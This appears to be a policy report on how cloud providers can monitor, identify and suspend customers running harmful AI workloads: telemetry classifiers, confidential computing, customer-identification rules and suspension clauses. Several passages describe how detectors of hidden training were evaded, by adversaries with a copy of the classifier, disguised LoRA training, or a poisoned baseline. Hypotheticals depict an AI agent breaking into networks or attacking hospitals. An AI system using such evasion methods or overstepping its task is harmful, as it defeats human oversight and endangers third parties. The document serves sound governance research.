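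The toughest opponent had a copy of the classifier. It could train while the copy's suspicion score was low and switch to other work when the score rose. Attacks that exploited the classifier's workings evaded the version they were built against up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar attacks, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of new ones. An ordinary cloud customer would not have a copy of the provider's classifier unless the provider used a published one, such as Rahman and Tajdari's.

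Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) argue in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that software under the data-centre operator's control reads the built-in counters, so a dishonest operator could replace the readings or replay old ones. This matters most to a government inspector who distrusts the owner of the machines, and less to a cloud provider, which owns its machines and distrusts only the tenant. For cases where nobody can trust the host or the chip, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measuring delays in calculation and memory access instead.

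Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of other work, sampling about ten million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update during training was especially easy to recognise, because the chip is moving data through memory at that point and draws less power.

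Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, though it had not been trained on them. The fourth mixed inference with occasional LoRA updates, which train a small add-on to the model, and detection fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect a dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises made training 28% to 69% slower, so a customer hiding it would have to rent more chips or wait longer. But the researchers used only one GPU, and a provider would have to install and maintain a sensor on each machine it wanted to monitor.

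A meter at the entrance to the building would be cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one and searched its readings for the one-second training rhythm, allowing for drift as chips slow down or overheat. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed only two readings a second.

Seven of the eight disguises tested did not defeat the method. The eighth, extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle, hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

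All the power data in that study came from a simulated data centre, where one job used nine-tenths of the AI power. In a building shared by hundreds of tenants, a single meter might reveal a dominant training run, but it could not identify which account the run belonged to and would not isolate a small customer's power use.

A more basic limit is that all these experiments look for hidden training, because the proposed rules and international agreements behind them are mostly about training. A criminal's chatbot or hacking agent runs inference, so a perfect classifier would label it as inference and raise no alarm. Classification could still help a provider check a customer's promise to stop training, but the provider needs other evidence to know that a model is doing harm.

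### What confidential computing hides

On an ordinary rented machine, someone with enough control over the host system can read the customer's memory, even if the contract forbids it. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by using hardware encryption to protect data while they are in use. It is meant for customers such as hospitals, which may not want to trust a cloud company's staff with patients' records, and AI developers who want to protect their model weights.

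*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how confidential computing works on Nvidia's H100. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The main processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host system does not have. The virtual machine and the GPU set up further keys to encrypt the data that pass between them. The GPU decrypts the data inside a protected part of its memory, which a hardware barrier blocks the host from accessing.

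Before sending anything secret, the customer can ask the GPU for an attestation report, a signed record of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compare it with approved values from Nvidia. The signature depends on a secret built into the chip, so a provider cannot pass off an altered GPU as a genuine one.

Confidential mode still exposes some information to the host. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers, through which the host normally manages the chip, and found that 99.78% of the fields returned zero in this mode. Another 1,042 fields returned a value, and Nvidia has not publicly explained what most of its registers do. The contents of commands sent to the GPU were encrypted, but much of their metadata was not, so a host could see when commands were issued and completed. The time taken by larger transfers also hinted at their size. A provider might therefore learn something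 about the timing of a job without being able to read the model or its answers.

According to Nvidia, the full confidential mode also disables the chip's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. The provider loses this telemetry but keeps its billing records and can still measure electricity use from outside. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found no increase in energy use on the newer B200. Power measurements should therefore remain useful in principle, although encryption slows communication between chips and may change the power pattern that a classifier has learned to recognize.

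The protection now slows AI work little enough for ordinary use, and a criminal running a chatbot could accept the slowdown as easily as a hospital could. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing vendor, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Poorly configured inference software slowed by 30% to 40%. Nvidia's tests of a large language model on another recent chip include slowdowns of around 4%.

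Confidential computing protects the secrecy and integrity of the work but not its availability, so the provider can still switch the machine off. Gu and colleagues state that whoever controls the host can deny service at will. The provider also decides whether to offer the feature, because its controls are on the host. However, the provider cannot quietly turn off the protection to look at a running job because, according to an article in ACM Queue, the change takes effect only after the GPU is reset. The chip's security processor is designed to wipe the memory and delete the keys before a reset exposes anything.

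### Letting customers prove what they run

The same hardware could help an honest customer answer a provider's questions. Heim and colleagues describe how the customer could run a program inside the protected environment and have the hardware certify the result. A developer might prove that its model had passed a particular safety test, or that it had not used a certain dataset, without revealing the model or the data.

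A provider could ask for proof that a deployed model's weights match a known model and that its software includes a particular misuse filter. This would make it harder to rent GPUs for a model stripped of its safeguards. But someone would have to examine the software before approving it, and again after each important change. The proof also wouldn't reveal anything about the users, who can misuse a model even with all its filters in place, as happens on managed services.

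When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested these methods in everyday commercial use. One proposal for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive material to the checker, which defeats much of the purpose. More crudely, providers could have customers declare what they are running, compare the declaration with the telemetry, and investigate only if the two disagree.

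In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether the current supplied to one H200 could reveal undeclared work. He recorded the current while the GPU did its declared work, which was inference interrupted by idle periods, and trained a detector to notice anything else without giving it examples of forbidden work. The detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the model running on the GPU had only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and the training was disguised in only one way.

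The check depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the alarm was on for almost all of the GPU's idle time, so this mistake is easy to notice. A dishonest customer can cause a worse failure by training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one form of disguised training completely. It still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test of the alarm would not have revealed the problem.

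A cloud provider could guard against this by making the recordings itself with software it has approved. That would be practical for a customer who runs the same model for months. It would work poorly for a research laboratory, because its programs may change several times a day and each change could set off the alarm.

### The argument over inspection

Inspecting customers' machines raises objections about both privacy and competition. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies' terms generally prohibit them from accessing customer data without permission, except to maintain the system or meet a legal demand. They considered routine access to code and data unacceptable. A safety inspection of Anthropic's rented machines could show Google or SpaceX how a rival trains its models or what its customers ask.

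Telemetry avoids some of this problem. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their once-a-second readings preserve privacy because they contain no weights, training data or text. This argument is persuasive for slow, simple readings but less so for detailed ones. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights, and even to reconstruct users' text. A provider that installs better sensors to catch abuse may therefore collect private information it promised not to read.

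The safety case for letting providers inspect content is that it is often the only evidence of purpose. A person banned from a managed service can rent GPUs, install an open-weight model and continue without anyone reading the content. If the harm is serious, such as a model helping to attack hospitals, it is hard to defend a rule that forbids the provider from ever looking.

Even so, routine inspection of every rented GPU seems hard to justify. It would expose the secrets of thousands of honest customers, and a careful criminal could evade it by using confidential computing, which slows the work by a few percent. Inspection prompted by a specific complaint is easier to justify, because the provider already has a reason to suspect one account and can limit what its staff read. Heim and colleagues likewise suggest spot checks after suspicious events. If the customer's work is encrypted, the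 provider can ask for an explanation or a technical proof, and it can still shut off the GPUs if neither is convincing.

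## Identifying the customer behind an account

A cloud company can switch off a machine without knowing who rents it. But it needs the customer's real identity to find their other accounts, judge whether their explanation is believable, and refuse them when they return with a new email address. Checks to establish that identity are called customer identification, or know-your-customer (KYC), a term borrowed from banking.

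### What providers ask for today

Most people can open an account with a large cloud company in a few minutes, using an email address, a phone number and a payment card. The company checks that the phone and the card work. These checks mainly protect the company against unpaid bills, and a person with a spare phone and someone else's card can often pass them.

New accounts usually cannot rent many GPUs. To rent more, the customer has to request a higher limit and may have to say what the machines are for. A firm that wants thousands of GPUs negotiates with the provider's sales staff, who check its finances before reserving the hardware. Providers therefore know their largest customers well but have little information about their smallest. Some small GPU-rental companies ask for even less information and accept cryptocurrency.

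Customers may face further checks before they can use restricted models. OpenAI has asked some business customers for a government identity document before letting them use certain models, and Anthropic vets security testers through its Cyber Verification Program.

A cloud company's record of a small business customer may contain only the name of the person who entered the card number. When a company opens a bank account, an American bank generally has to identify the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. The bank may also ask where the money came from, and it watches for payments that don't fit the customer's business. Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000. In 2023, Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* compared this rule with a plan to make cloud companies report large purchases of computing.

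### American rules and proposals

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make infrastructure providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers for attacks and disappeared before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a reporting requirement for AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

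The US Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and IP addresses, and to identify the owners of customers that were companies. American customers would have been exempt, but providers would still have had to check every customer to find out who was foreign. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to also record American customers whose computing reached frontier levels.

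California's SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to record the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer, whatever their nationality, who bought enough computing power to train one of the largest models. Providers would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down everything that customer was using to train or run models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law California adopted a year later, puts its duties on developers and doesn't require cloud providers to identify their customers.

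Since then, American policy has concentrated on China. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but the companies could apparently still rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule to prevent this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country on an American restricted list.

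The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chips in data centres that share work count towards the same total. Providers already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

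Chip sellers must now collect the results of a foreign data centre's identity checks on its clients, including who owns those clients directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule applies to a permitted customer who trains or supplies models for a restricted one.

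This rule is the closest the United States has come to requiring customer identification for AI computing, but it requires checks for links to certain countries, not for harmful use, so a British fraudster would pass. The rule's text also excludes data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. Congress has not passed it, so a court may have to decide whether BIS already had that power.

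| Measure | Whom it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign customers of American infrastructure providers | President Trump did not revoke it with the Biden order, but it depends on a Commerce rule to take effect |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Foreign customers who train highly capable models | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Foreign customers, their owners and foreign resellers | Apparently still only a proposal |
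| California SB 1047 | Any customer with enough computing to train one of the largest models | Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| BIS interim rule (2026) | Companies with headquarters or parents in restricted countries that rent from data centres outside the United States | In force since 19 November; BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign adversaries who use controlled chips through the cloud | Not law on 18 November |
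| AI OVERWATCH Act | Chinese buyers and remote users of the most advanced chips | Under discussion for the annual defence bill |

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties support adding some chip restrictions to the defence bill. The restrictions under discussion would add to the controls on China but would not create a general identity check.

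The European Union and the United Kingdom appear to have no close equivalent. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires companies that register internet domain names to verify customers' details, but its duties for cloud companies mostly concern the security of their own systems. China has the strictest rules of the three. Its Cybersecurity Law requires real names for internet access and online publishing, and Chinese cloud companies link accounts to an identity card or business registration. Since 2023, China has also required services that generate text, images or video to verify their users' identities. Chinese providers therefore have better records for tracing an account, though the state can use the same records to find its critics.

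### Egan and Heim's scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that providers identify customers whose AI computing exceeds a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the American government. The government would set the threshold with industry's help, so that it covered the development of high-risk frontier models but left out most customers. The government would need enough expert staff to run the scheme, and other countries would need similar rules so that customers could not avoid the checks by renting computing power abroad.

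In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a separate comment on export controls, Heim and Egan explain why rented computing suits this approach. A provider can restrict or end access at any time, whereas a company that sells a chip loses that control. An identity check would add the missing information about who the end user is.

A customer with 758 H100s, just over the limit in the BIS rule, would need more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110 at 40% of the chips' peak speed. Other proposals set the threshold by the speed of the whole cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites a figure of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The BIS threshold is more than a hundred times lower because it is meant to restrict China's access, not to pick out the few companies training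 the largest models.

Any fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, so a dangerous model may later fall below the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing power. Egan and Heim's proposed "dynamic" threshold addresses the same problem, but lowering the threshold also subjects more ordinary customers to it.

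### Where the checks fail

A fraudster running an open-weight model on eight H100s is far below any threshold designed for training, and uses about 1% of what the BIS rule allows. A threshold of eight chips would cover large numbers of students, researchers and small firms, and a criminal could avoid it by renting four chips.

A larger customer can stay under a limit by splitting an order, for example by renting 500 GPUs from each of four companies instead of 2,000 from one. This is awkward for training but easy for inference, because each copy of a model can answer requests on its own. A provider can look for accounts that share a card, an address or a pattern of logins, but only among its own customers. The BIS rule adds data centres together only if they share work. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split cash deposits to stay under $10,000. American law makes that a crime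 in itself, but no general rule forbids splitting an order for computing.

A cloud provider can verify a reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the reseller's clients. The BIS rule addresses this by making each supplier ask about the next company down the chain. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) expects suppliers to demand more documents from distributors and resellers, and faster. That should improve the records, but only if the reseller is honest or somebody checks its answers. In an emergency, the provider also needs the reseller to identify the right client within minutes, and ownership documents will not help much with that.

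A stolen account is harder to trace to the person using it, because every document in it may be genuine and the provider's records identify the victim rather than the intruder. A stricter check when the account was opened would only have made those records more convincing. Verified contact details still have some value, because the provider can phone the real customer, learn that the activity is not theirs, and lock out the intruder without shutting down the customer's business. A check at each login, such as a hardware security key, would do more to prevent the theft.

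Even when a customer is honest, its record may identify the company but not the nationality of the employees using the account. This gap became important in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led AWS to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

### Megaspeed and the problem of ownership

Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can hide who controls a customer. An identity check may confirm that the company exists and that its director is a real person without revealing whose instructions the director follows. The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how difficult it can be to establish who controls a customer, even with billions of dollars at stake. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating whether the company helped restricted chips reach China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and American officials announced no charges in their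 joint statement of November 2026.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). In March 2023 it changed its name and passed to Huang Le Limited, and that November it passed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company. Company records list Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm.

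*Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed's original parent was a Chinese gaming company and that Huang Le Limited was registered in the British Virgin Islands. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days after the second sale. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 but had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Fast-growing companies often borrow to buy equipment, so the gap does not prove that anyone used Megaspeed to hide their identity, but a bank would want to know who had provided the money.

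Accounts conflict on who controlled Megaspeed. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that Nvidia's own inspections had found all the chips in place. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls Alice Huang, a former executive also known as Huang Le, the controlling shareholder. Company records list Swiftdata as the owner. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes Huang as chief executive at the time of an inspection in June 2025, more than a year after her directorship had ended. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 but has not told reporters what position she held before then.

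These facts could fit an ordinary company that changed hands or one with a hidden controller. Khaleej Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the second view, asking whether Nvidia had sold to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Liang also found that a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. A lender or a very large customer can influence a company without owning any of it, so checking only share registers would miss such a relationship.

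The investigation was slow compared with a suspension. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, but Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six related firms to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Nvidia's decision could stop new sales but did not switch off the chips Megaspeed already had.

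An owner can get around a blacklist by setting up a new company that is not on it. In September 2025, BIS adopted a rule that automatically extended restrictions to firms at least half-owned by listed ones. It then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Even when such a rule is in force, it works only if somebody finds the true owner.

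### Whether stricter checks are worth the cost

Good identity records would make some suspensions faster and more accurate. Suppose a provider learns that a rented machine is attacking a hospital. If the account belongs to a verified security company, the provider can call the company's emergency contact and ask whether the hospital ordered a test. If records show that the account's owner has several others, the provider can suspend them all together before the attacker switches between them. If the provider has only an email address and nobody replies, it has to choose between waiting and cutting off a customer who may be innocent.

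A provider should not wait until it is certain of a customer's identity to stop an attack in progress. It only needs to identify the right account, and it can restore the machine later if it was wrong. The customer's identity becomes more important over the following hours and days, when the provider decides whether to restore service and the police look for the person responsible.

Stricter identity checks cost money and are hardest on small customers without lawyers or company documents. Providers would also have to store more identity papers, which could be stolen. Some people have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists running a model on leaked files in a country that jails journalists. A Lawfare article on the Biden-era proposals warned that the rules could also worry foreign governments about privacy, dependence on American companies and the reach of American law.

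Criminals may move to a provider that doesn't make these checks, and so may honest companies that want to avoid delay. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. The BIS rule limits such moves by also covering American-controlled chips in foreign data centres. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia has separately told data-centre operators to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. But Nvidia can put pressure on an operator only while that operator wants more chips, and neither measure checks whether a customer is a criminal.

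Thorough identity checks are easiest to justify for large orders. A provider about to rent out several hundred GPUs already negotiates a contract, so asking who owns the customer and who is paying adds little work. Asking the same of everyone who rents eight GPUs would burden many honest people, and a determined criminal could still use a stolen identity. For small accounts, it seems better to keep the initial check light and ask for more when a credible complaint arrives or the account's behaviour changes sharply. The provider can pause the machines while it waits for an answer.

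## The contractual right to suspend a customer

A cloud provider that pauses a customer's machines stops supplying something the customer is paying for, so it needs a contract that allows the pause. AWS, Microsoft and Google all reserve this right in their standard terms. Those terms differ on whether the customer must have broken a rule and on how long the provider has to wait before suspending service.

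### What the standard terms allow

AWS has the broadest right of the three. Under its customer agreement, last updated in June (AWS, 2026), it can suspend all or part of a service "immediately upon notice" to the customer, without waiting for a reply. It can do so if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, could harm other customers' systems, could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability, or could be fraudulent. It can also suspend for material breach, unpaid bills or insolvency.

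Ending the contract usually takes longer than suspending a customer. AWS can terminate for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can terminate immediately to comply with the law or a government request, or if the problem behind a suspension is impossible to fix or the customer has not fixed it within 30 days.

Two Microsoft documents deal with suspension, and they are hard to reconcile. Microsoft's terms for online services, as of August 2026, let it suspend a customer who violates its acceptable-use policy. It must give reasonable notice unless it believes it has to act immediately, and it must suspend no more than is reasonably necessary. It can also limit access to an AI service if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the customer's use or the model's output violates the policy or Microsoft's code of conduct for AI.

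The general Microsoft Customer Agreement gives Microsoft less freedom to suspend customers, at least in a UK copy that apparently dates from before August 2024. That copy lets Microsoft suspend a customer only during a material breach and after 30 days' notice. Microsoft can skip the notice if a payment fails, or if it reasonably believes it must act at once to protect the customer's data or its own systems. An AI agent attacking a hospital's network would not clearly meet either condition. If the two documents conflict, the general agreement prevails. Microsoft could argue that they grant separate rights and so do not conflict, but a customer could plausibly dispute that.

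Under older Google terms for British public bodies, reproduced in the contract clause database Law Insider, Google notifies the customer of a violation and may suspend the service if the customer has not corrected it within 24 hours. According to a Google help page from late 2024, Google may suspend a project without warning in an emergency security issue. Google's *Project suspension guidelines* add that a suspension shuts down the project's workloads and locks out its users.

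The table compares what these terms mean for the customer's data and money. The Microsoft entries come from the older UK agreement.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 30 days to retrieve it after most terminations, if the customer has paid; no such promise if AWS ends the contract for cause | A separate data-protection addendum applies | Users lose access to a suspended project |
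| Fees | The customer owes whatever AWS bills during the suspension, though AWS may choose not to bill | Unpaid invoices fall due at once if Microsoft terminates for breach | The customer pays for charges caused by its own poor security |
| Provider's liability to the customer | At most 12 months' payments for the service concerned; nothing for lost profits or downtime | At most 12 months' fees and nothing for lost revenue, except after gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Standard terms have used a similar 12-month cap |

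These caps make a mistaken suspension cheap for the provider, so fear of damages is a weak reason to hesitate. If AWS wrongly cut off a customer that had spent $1 million on the affected service over the past year, AWS would generally owe at most $1 million, and probably far less, because the agreement excludes liability for lost profits and downtime.

The customer may lose much more, particularly if its only copy of a model's weights is on the suspended machines. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Fine Print* (2025) warns that cloud contracts often give customers 30 days or less to retrieve their data, and that most do not require the provider to maintain its usual support during that time.

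### Negotiated contracts and the largest AI developers

Small customers accept the standard terms by clicking a button, while large ones can negotiate an enterprise agreement. Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner who had earlier run an internet provider's abuse department, writes in CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* (2021) that negotiation can win a customer more time to fix a breach and more notice of changes. The acceptable-use policy is not negotiable, but the customer can get the provider to agree in writing on what it means. A security firm that breaks into clients' networks at their request may need such an agreement, and so may an AI developer that tests its models' hacking skills.

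Even a customer that spends a lot may not have a negotiated contract. Some start-ups have never heard of enterprise agreements, and others use the standard terms for months while they negotiate one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have surely negotiated their main hosting contracts, but the suspension clauses do not appear to be public. The known details of Anthropic's contracts concern spending commitments and exit periods. Outsiders don't know whether Amazon could suspend Anthropic's machines if Claude endangered a third party, or only if Anthropic broke the contract. They also don't know how much notice Amazon would have to give, or whether Anthropic would have to keep paying towards its $110 billion commitment while its machines were off.

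Law Insider's *Termination by AWS Clause Samples* includes a clause from an addendum in which an unnamed customer committed to spending a certain amount with AWS. If AWS ends the contract for cause, the customer must pay a "Return Amount", presumably to give back discounts or credits. This doesn't mean Anthropic agreed to anything similar.

### From complaint to suspension

Enforcement typically starts with an outside complaint or an automated alert. The provider's abuse department then tells the customer what the violation is and what action it has taken, or will take if the customer doesn't fix the problem. The provider gives customers time to fix the problem and suspends those that don't.

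According to Leong, providers' patience with a customer depends on the customer's contract. Providers may assume that customers on click-through terms are fraudsters until they prove otherwise, so automated systems can suspend them immediately. With enterprise customers, providers usually assume an accident, such as a salesperson sending spam or an intruder hijacking a machine. They offer help and often exempt these customers from automated enforcement entirely. In Computer Weekly, Leong adds that if a provider must act against such a customer, it will probably quarantine the part causing trouble and leave the rest running.

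Even enterprise customers cannot delay repairs indefinitely. Some asked Leong how to get more than 30 days to deal with a hijacked machine after their provider demanded that they fix it immediately because it endangered others. Providers can also move from warnings to suspension or termination after repeated violations.

The suspension process can go wrong for honest customers. Fortune (2016) reported that Google warned CareSet, a start-up, about unexpected network traffic. CareSet's staff found the email unclear and could not open the remedy it linked to. By then three days had passed, and Google shut CareSet down.

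Three days was too short for CareSet, but it would be far too long to leave a harmful AI system running. A system that attacked one hospital a minute would reach 1,440 during a 24-hour correction period. Leong's sequence suits problems such as spam, where another day of harm is tolerable and the customer is best placed to find the cause. When an AI system is causing harm within minutes, the provider should stop the offending part before contacting anyone. AWS's contract plainly allows this, and Google's emergency exception probably does too. Whether Microsoft can do the same depends on which of its documents governs.

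The larger obstacle is the practice of exempting enterprise customers from automated enforcement, because these customers tend to have the most computing power and the most users. The practice is reasonable in that automated systems make mistakes, and a mistaken suspension may not be reversed quickly. Google says on its help page that it will answer most appeals within two business days, which is a long outage for a hospital's booking system. The appeal process also suits AI poorly, because Google asks the customer to explain the cause, the repairs and whether the behaviour was intentional, and the owner of an agent that misbehaved may need days to work out why. Providers that are to suspend large customers within minutes also need staff who can restore service within hours.

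### When no rule forbids the harm

An AI agent might break into another company's network to complete a harmless task that a customer gave it. Microsoft's policy forbids customers to use a service "to try to gain unauthorized access" to a network, but this customer could argue that it never tried. Microsoft would do better to rely on its broader ban on illegal use. AWS avoids this argument by making customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it.

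Suspension is harder to justify when a model could cause harm but has not yet done so. For example, researchers might find that a hosted model gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen, although no customer has asked for them. AWS could reasonably call this a security risk to third parties and suspend the model's use. Microsoft's right to restrict an AI service depends on a suspected violation, as does Google's older 24-hour clause. Google's October 2025 acceptable-use policy, which it has since replaced, forbade illegal activity, including violence that can cause death (Google, 2025), but a dangerous ability is not in itself an illegal activity.

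A provider in this position can write a new rule. Leong notes that providers usually reserve the right to change an acceptable-use policy without notice, and AWS's changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Microsoft generally keeps its terms fixed during a subscription. But under the older UK agreement, a subscription to a service billed by usage lasts only one billing period, so a new rule might apply to those customers within weeks. Ending the agreement without cause would take longer, since Microsoft must give 60 days' notice and let current subscriptions run out.

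On a managed model service, the provider may prefer to withdraw the model from everyone. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function of a service, except in an emergency or when it must act to comply with the law. Since June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the company's AI code of conduct has expressly covered models that Microsoft does not itself sell. These appear to include Claude in Foundry, so Microsoft has its own rule to enforce there, even though Anthropic does the monitoring.

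### Parler and Nayara Energy

Parler was a social network that ran on AWS and attracted many supporters of President Trump. AWS had complained for weeks about posts encouraging violence. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler that its moderation was inadequate and cut off its service late on 10 January. Parler sued the next day, claiming that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach and had conspired with Twitter to destroy a competitor.

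On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore Parler's service. Parler had not denied breaching the contract, which let AWS suspend or terminate immediately for a breach, so the 30-day period did not help Parler. Rothstein found almost no evidence of a conspiracy and rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host violent posts while the case continued.

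Parler stayed offline until 15 February, about five weeks, and returned with a smaller host. It dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court instead, so the federal case ended with only the preliminary ruling from January. AWS has since narrowed the clause. In 2021 it could terminate a customer immediately whenever it had the right to suspend them. It can still suspend immediately, but it must now generally wait 30 days before terminating if the problem is fixable.

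Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, for a reason unrelated to how Nayara used them. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts a few days later. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on 28 July, arguing that it had paid for its licences, that Microsoft had acted without notice, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July and Nayara ended the case, so the court never ruled on these arguments.

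The UK copy of Microsoft's agreement, which may have differed from Nayara's contract, lets Microsoft suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that continuing the service would violate trade laws or expose Microsoft to sanctions. Governments can also order suspensions under their own powers, regardless of the contract. Unlike Parler, Nayara could argue that it had done nothing wrong under its contract. A developer whose model turned out to be dangerous without breaking any rule could make the same argument.

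### Liability to people outside the contract

A contract's liability cap does not bind third parties. If a customer's AI system attacks a hospital, the hospital may try to sue the cloud provider. AWS requires its customers to cover such claims, but it is unlikely to recover much from a criminal who signed up with a stolen card.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American hosts some protection. Courts may not treat a host as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and a host is not liable for restricting objectionable material in good faith. SiliconANGLE (2021) lists federal crimes, sex trafficking and intellectual property as exceptions, and says providers are likely to enforce their policies more strictly in those areas. Section 230 may also not block a customer's lawsuit over a specific broken promise, so the suspension clause remains the provider's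 main defence against its own customers.

Courts have not settled how far Section 230 covers AI. The law does not protect anyone from liability for information they helped to create. A company that only rents out GPUs can argue that its customer's model wrote the harmful text, but this argument is weaker for a company that runs the model itself on a managed service. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023 that AI-generated text might fall outside the law's protection. Section 230 also deals only with information, so it may be of little use to a host whose customer's AI agent has broken into a network.

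Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to hosts of all sizes since February 2024, a host is not liable for illegal information that a customer stores if the host doesn't know about it. Once the host knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the information or block access in order to keep this exemption. The act sets no deadline in hours and imposes no general duty to monitor customers. Hosts that look for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith keep the exemption. A host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must normally give reasons, and the act does not protect it from a claim that it broke the contract.

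This exemption covers information that customers provide, which could include a model they upload to rented machines. It applies less clearly to answers that a cloud company's own managed service generates. Losing the exemption does not automatically make a host liable, because national law decides liability. But a detailed complaint can give a European host the knowledge that ends its exemption, so a host that waits for the customer's explanation takes a legal risk.

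## Technical ways to stop a hosted model

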